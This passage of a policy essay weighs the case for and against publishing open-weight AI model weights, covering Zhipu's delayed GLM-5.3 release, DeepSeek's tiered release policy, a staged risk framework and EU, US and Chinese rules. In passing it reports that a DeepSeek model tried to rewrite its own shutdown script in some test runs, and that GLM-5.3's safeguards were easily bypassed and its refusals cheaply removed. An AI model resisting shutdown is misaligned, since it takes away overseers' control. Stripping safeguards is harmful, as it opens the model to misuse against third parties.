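The argument is strongest for a developer whose model is no better than those already public, and weakest for the leader. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, no other open-weight model was known to be nearly as good at building exploits, so Zhipu could not say that others had already released a comparable one. Only a handful of companies are in that position at any time. If each publishes because it expects the others to, they may all release models that they would have preferred to withhold together. Restraint by these few companies could therefore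 do a lot, but American restraint alone would do little at present because most of the companies are Chinese.

### Concentration of power

Withholding a model has risks too, and the baseline should include them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. She also led a 2023 paper that Kapoor and colleagues list among those warning that public weights could help malicious users.

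The companies that control the best closed models decide who may use them, what they will answer and when they change. In Fable 5's first days, according to the Stimson Center, Anthropic's system passed requests that looked like distillation attempts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 without telling the user. AI researchers protested, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Nobody can do this to a model that people run themselves. Governments can also use access to closed models as leverage over the companies, and the Stimson Center suspects that politics played a part in the June order.

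Political freedom is another reason to want models that no company or government can switch off. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in *Journal of Democracy*, presents them as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments. But those governments can download the same models. The February essay asserts that China, Russia and others already use models like DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. Amodei most fears an authoritarian state with the world's strongest AI, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether that state publishes the weights.

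Open weights also spread power less widely than supporters hope. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that open weights will not solve every problem of democratic control or accountability. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. If most people build on a few open models, as they now do on Qwen, a flaw in one of them can spread to thousands of products.

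The argument from power is still a good one, and a marginal-risk calculation easily misses it because nobody can quantify it. It justifies keeping capable open-weight models available, but gives less support to releasing every new model immediately, because a six-month-old model still offers users an alternative. The case for immediate release would be stronger if closed models pulled far ahead, or if governments used safety rules to keep open developers permanently behind.

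### Where the comparison with open-source software breaks

Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software, which runs most of the internet. Its success proved wrong the companies that had expected software to advance only if they guarded their code. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, begins with this history. The signatories argue that open models, like open software, are safer because many people can examine them, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

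This is partly true. Outsiders have found many weaknesses in open-weight models, and research on tamper resistance requires the weights. Some open-source security tools also help both attackers and defenders. Metasploit, for example, a free tool for testing networks by breaking into them, has been public for over twenty years.

A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can read the code and send in a correction of a few lines, but a researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous advice can't open the weights and correct a line. Usually only more training helps, and it may cause new problems. Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the French AI company Pleias, supports the goal of an AI commons but thinks the software tradition doesn't fit. She writes in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that "there is no open source AI" in the sense in which there is open-source software.

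The most important difference is who gets hurt. A flaw in a web server mainly endangers its operators and users, so the operators have good reason to install the fix. A model that helps with attacks endangers other people, and anyone who wants to misuse it will keep the old version even after a better one is released. Having many people examine the weights can therefore make a model more reliable for honest users without making it harder to misuse.

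### The public positions and the money behind them

Fortune (2026) reports that Huang shared the July letter in his first post on X, adding that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". He told Axios that relying on a single model would create a single point of attack and leave the world much more vulnerable. He also wants Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone and to make it safer through testing and quick fixes. He has a clear commercial interest, because he expects cheap models to bring in more users, who will need more chips. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said. But Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) notes that Nvidia is also a major partner and supplier to two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that critics suspect those companies' warnings about risk also protect their market position.

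None of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, so it looked like a dispute between two groups of businesses. But Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, also lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon, though not Anthropic. OpenAI's staff have been more critical. Dean Ball wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

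Amodei answered the letter in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some areas. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation. The last two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei denies that protecting American companies from competition has ever been his goal, and his opposition to a ban supports his denial, since a ban would have helped Anthropic.

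Lambert has an interest in the matter, as he has built open models and his newsletter business is among the letter's later signatories. He still accepts that hacking could be a red line beyond which releasing a model becomes "morally grey". He also argues that running a model as large as Mythos might take around 100 chips and $10,000 a day, which few attackers can afford. Kimi K3 needs far less, so his estimate is only limited reassurance about later models.

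In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), published the day after Amodei's statement, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains that interests on every side have made the debate shallow. He has a point, but an argument that helps someone's business can still be right. Concessions that people make against their own interests are more informative. Amodei concedes that harmless open weights are a public good, Lambert concedes that some models may be too dangerous to publish, and the letter's signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release.

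With those concessions, much of the disagreement is about whether wide access to a powerful model helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests before release to settle the question. The evidence from hacking is mixed, since an open model can help well-run software companies while putting hospitals at risk. Amodei has the stronger case in biology, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic, and by then the weights would be on thousands of computers.

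## Who decides on release, and under what rules

Developers now nearly always decide by themselves whether to publish a model's weights. Zhipu and DeepSeek both set conditions for publishing weights in the second half of 2026. Amodei's mandatory tests would take part of the decision away from developers. The EU, the United States and China have rules that affect the decision, but most deal with documentation, hosted services or chips.

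### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. According to KIberblick, Zhipu said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Reuters quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

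Zhipu first gave vetted security partners access to the model in controlled settings. It also offered access through its API, its coding subscription and its programming tool ZCode before the weights were public, according to SemiAnalysis, and planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It published the weights on 28 August.

Zhipu had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, added software that screens risky requests, and set up monitoring of the model's work. Only the refusal training is part of the download. Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

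The partners' tests apparently didn't lead Zhipu to make the model less capable. Its ExploitBench score was 54.4% both in the August announcement and on the model card two weeks later, though Zhipu may not have repeated the test. Zhipu doesn't appear to have said what result would have stopped the release. Anthropic's researchers later got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques.

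The delay probably helped defenders more than it improved the model. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Fixing them all in two weeks would have meant fixing 174 a day, so many projects presumably needed longer.

Zhipu also changed the licence, from MIT for GLM-5.2 to its own for GLM-5.3. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026) reports that anyone may run the model, fine-tune it and sell products built with it, but organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review before offering it to others as a hosted service. This rule affects a few giant cloud companies. An attacker might prefer a small host with weaker checks on its customers, and such a host needs no review.

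The delay didn't apply to all of the company's models. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Zhipu released a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with its weights in the same fortnight, after testing it publicly under a false name.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for future releases. Five months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had given the company a failing grade.

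DeepSeek grades a model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. A model with unremarkable general scores can therefore still land in the top tier for biology. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the conditions:

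| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
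| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | The red-line analysis must also find a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek's safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. To estimate that risk, DeepSeek records each harm's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, and the risk the release adds, both alone and combined with earlier releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

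DeepSeek hasn't set a number for the margin. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the company relies on expert judgement and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis, so outsiders may know that a margin exists but be unable to check its size.

GLM-5.3 shows how much the tiers depend on the choice of test. By Zhipu's own figures, the model narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, which would put it in L3 for cyberattacks. On ExploitBench it trailed the leading closed models but beat other open-weight ones, which would put it in L2.

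The baseline for L1 also shifts as other developers release models. After Zhipu released GLM-5.3, DeepSeek could classify a model slightly weaker at hacking as L1 and skip the red-line analysis, even if both models were past the red line. DeepSeek could spot this problem in its record of cumulative risk, but the record helps only if the company acts on it.

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. When Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model in November, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without these filters and 12% with them. But as 赵 (2026) describes it in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek's test switches off only the protections around the service. Refusals trained into the weights would stay in place unless DeepSeek also removed them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the test could still underestimate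 what an attacker could do with the model.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The company also keeps the people who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy will be easier to believe once DeepSeek has held back a model it could have profited from releasing.

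### A procedure with most of its steps before release

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, is meant for any developer of a frontier open-weight model and divides the work into six stages. Most of what a developer can do at each stage has to happen before anyone downloads the weights:

| Stage | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | List possible misuse and accidents | Add newly discovered risks |
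| Set thresholds | Decide what would be unacceptable | Change the limits for the next model |
| Analyse risks | Test altered copies and give auditors full access | Repeat the tests, too late to withhold the weights |
| Evaluate risks | Put the model in the green, yellow or red zone | Change the zone, without recalling the model |
| Reduce risks | Filter training text, strengthen safeguards, stage access | Trace copies, issue warnings, ask hosts to act |
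| Govern | Name who decides and document the decision | Collect reports and work with companies that use the model |

A model belongs in the green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. The developer can publish the weights with normal documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving access only to vetted researchers or by hosting the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

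Suppose a company plans a model that may become good at virology. It has to think about release before pretraining, because that is when it must choose a filter for the training data. Filtering is one of its best safeguards, but it can't remove what the model has already learned. After training, the company would fine-tune a copy to give the most dangerous help it can, and compare that copy with models people already have. If the result is yellow, the company could let vaccine researchers use a hosted version while it improves the safeguards and tests again.

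Tse and colleagues also recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or type of release. GLM-5.3 is a good example of why, because later training alone made it much better at hacking.

The yellow zone is the weakest part of the procedure. For a closed model, the developer can manage this level of risk indefinitely by checking customers and filtering requests. For an open-weight model, most options only postpone full release, so the developer still needs a reason to believe the risk will be acceptable by then. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3's staged access as an example of their approach, but its safeguards failed easily afterwards. A better defence of the release would be that partners fixed enough software in the meantime, but nobody has shown that they did. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.3, also co-wrote the framework, so the example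 isn't an independent endorsement.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers can skip only the first two if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use.

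Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a downloadable model isn't free and open-source if its licence bans commercial use or adds restrictions above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence passes this test. Kimi K3's licence probably fails because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.3's status is doubtful because it requires a security review.

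The exemption doesn't apply to a model that poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. According to the Act's preamble, transparency and an open licence aren't enough to exempt such a model. Its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The law presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Published estimates and the 6ND rule put the best-documented open-weight models on these sides of the line:

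| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Presumed systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | No |

These figures are rough, and those from the 6ND rule (for Llama, GLM-5 and Olmo) leave out reinforcement learning. It is harder to tell which side of the line newer models are on. Amazon's Ergo would cross it after training on about 30 trillion tokens, slightly more than Zhipu used for GLM-5. If Kimi K3 also uses 5% of its parameters for each token, it would cross after 12 trillion, so it is probably above the line. GLM-5.3 could be on either side, depending on how much compute its later training took.

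A compute threshold therefore covers a Llama model from 2024 but may miss one that built working exploits for Firefox in 2026. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, which would make sense for GLM-5.3. But people may have downloaded the weights before the Commission has the evidence.

A company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become its legal provider. The Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold for this: the modification uses a third of the compute used to train the original model. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals for $1,200 would take less than a thousandth of that threshold, even if all the money were spent on compute.

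The Act allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model, though this would stop only new downloads. Fines are a stronger threat to companies that do business in Europe than to a foreign developer that only uploads a file.

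### From encouragement to talk of bans in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on models with public weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised support for open models. The Department of Energy has since started an initiative to promote them.

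The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the government was willing to restrict a model within days of its release. On 12 July, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that many sources were describing White House talks about an executive order on open models. He thought the order would probably cover only Chinese models and government use at first. But he thought the most likely next step was a ban or indefinite delay, within six months, for any open-weight model well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2.

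In September, Hedlin argued against prohibition and proposed that the government pay American developers to produce safer open-weight models. The government would set performance and safety criteria in advance and pay only for models that met them, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also wants closed developers to sell open developers the right to distil the closed models. The government payments could reward good safeguards before release, but they give Chinese developers no reason to change their plans.

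No general federal ban on publishing weights appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and American companies host Chinese models. The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since lifted, required an export licence for a hosted service, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

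American export law generally doesn't cover information that anyone can freely obtain. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires safety disclosures from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It doesn't forbid publishing the weights, and every model in the table above is below that threshold.

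### China's rules for services and support for open release

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or products that the Chinese public can't use. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A developer can therefore publish weights worldwide under lighter rules than it would face for offering a public chatbot in mainland China.

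The Chinese government has favoured open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source AI. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief on the commerce ministry's website, urges China to use DeepSeek's success to make AI cheaper and more widely available. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that government support has contributed substantially to China's open-weight models but may not last.

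According to Tse and colleagues, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and state which uses they prohibit. These are recommendations, and a warning does little to stop someone who intends to misuse a model.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted since January 2025 that the Chinese government would force companies to close their models, but the releases have continued. The government could still change course quickly if a Chinese model caused serious damage in China. Companies like Zhipu and DeepSeek may be able to make that less likely by controlling their own releases, though there is no direct evidence that this was their motive.

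### Why a ban comes too late for published files

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies kept circulating.

A national ban has the same problem on a larger scale because, as Lambert points out, criminals could still get the model from abroad. American companies would obey the ban and lose a tool they might have used for defence. However, a ban could reduce casual misuse, since some people would not look for an illegal copy.

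Removing a file from a website also fails if someone uploads a slightly altered version under another name. Tse and colleagues note that people often upload modified copies without the original model's restrictions on use. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

### Where controls could still work

Governments have the most power before release, while the developer still has the only copy. They could require independent tests of altered versions of the model and forbid publication if the results cross a red line. This would fix the main weakness of DeepSeek's policy, which leaves the decision to a committee made up mainly of its own staff. But American or European tests can't stop a release in China. Lambert fears that reviews would permanently slow open models, because closed developers have much better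 lobbyists and would get their models approved sooner.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope can remove dangerous files and restrict downloads. Cloud companies can check who rents large numbers of chips, and a company that runs a model for customers can monitor requests and ban accounts. These checks matter most for the biggest models, such as Kimi K3, because most people would have to rent the chips to run them.

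Checks on customers who rent computing power matter less for models that fit on private hardware. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum memory for GLM-5.3, which would fit on three H100s or a very expensive workstation. Attackers can also avoid the checks by hijacking other people's servers, as some have already done. Checking every customer would mean more surveillance of hospitals and researchers, who often choose open weights for privacy. Limiting the checks to very large rentals would avoid much of this, but would miss customers running smaller models.

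Export controls on advanced chips can slow the training of future models and make it harder to run large ones. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity, so it has considerable influence here. But the controls do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, and they affect a foreign university as much as a foreign attacker.

Chip controls may also fail to stop the next strong model, since open-weight developers have needed far less compute than closed ones. According to Particle.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips*, Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.2 without any Nvidia hardware. If so, it built the base for GLM-5.3 without the American chips that the controls target. The controls may still have delayed Zhipu or raised its costs.

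An agreement between the United States and China could apply to most of the companies that publish the strongest models, before those models are released. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that governments are far from reaching one. Hedlin argues that the US government would negotiate more credibly if American companies also had frontier open-weight models to restrict, because otherwise China could see a proposed safety standard as an attempt to hold back its industry.
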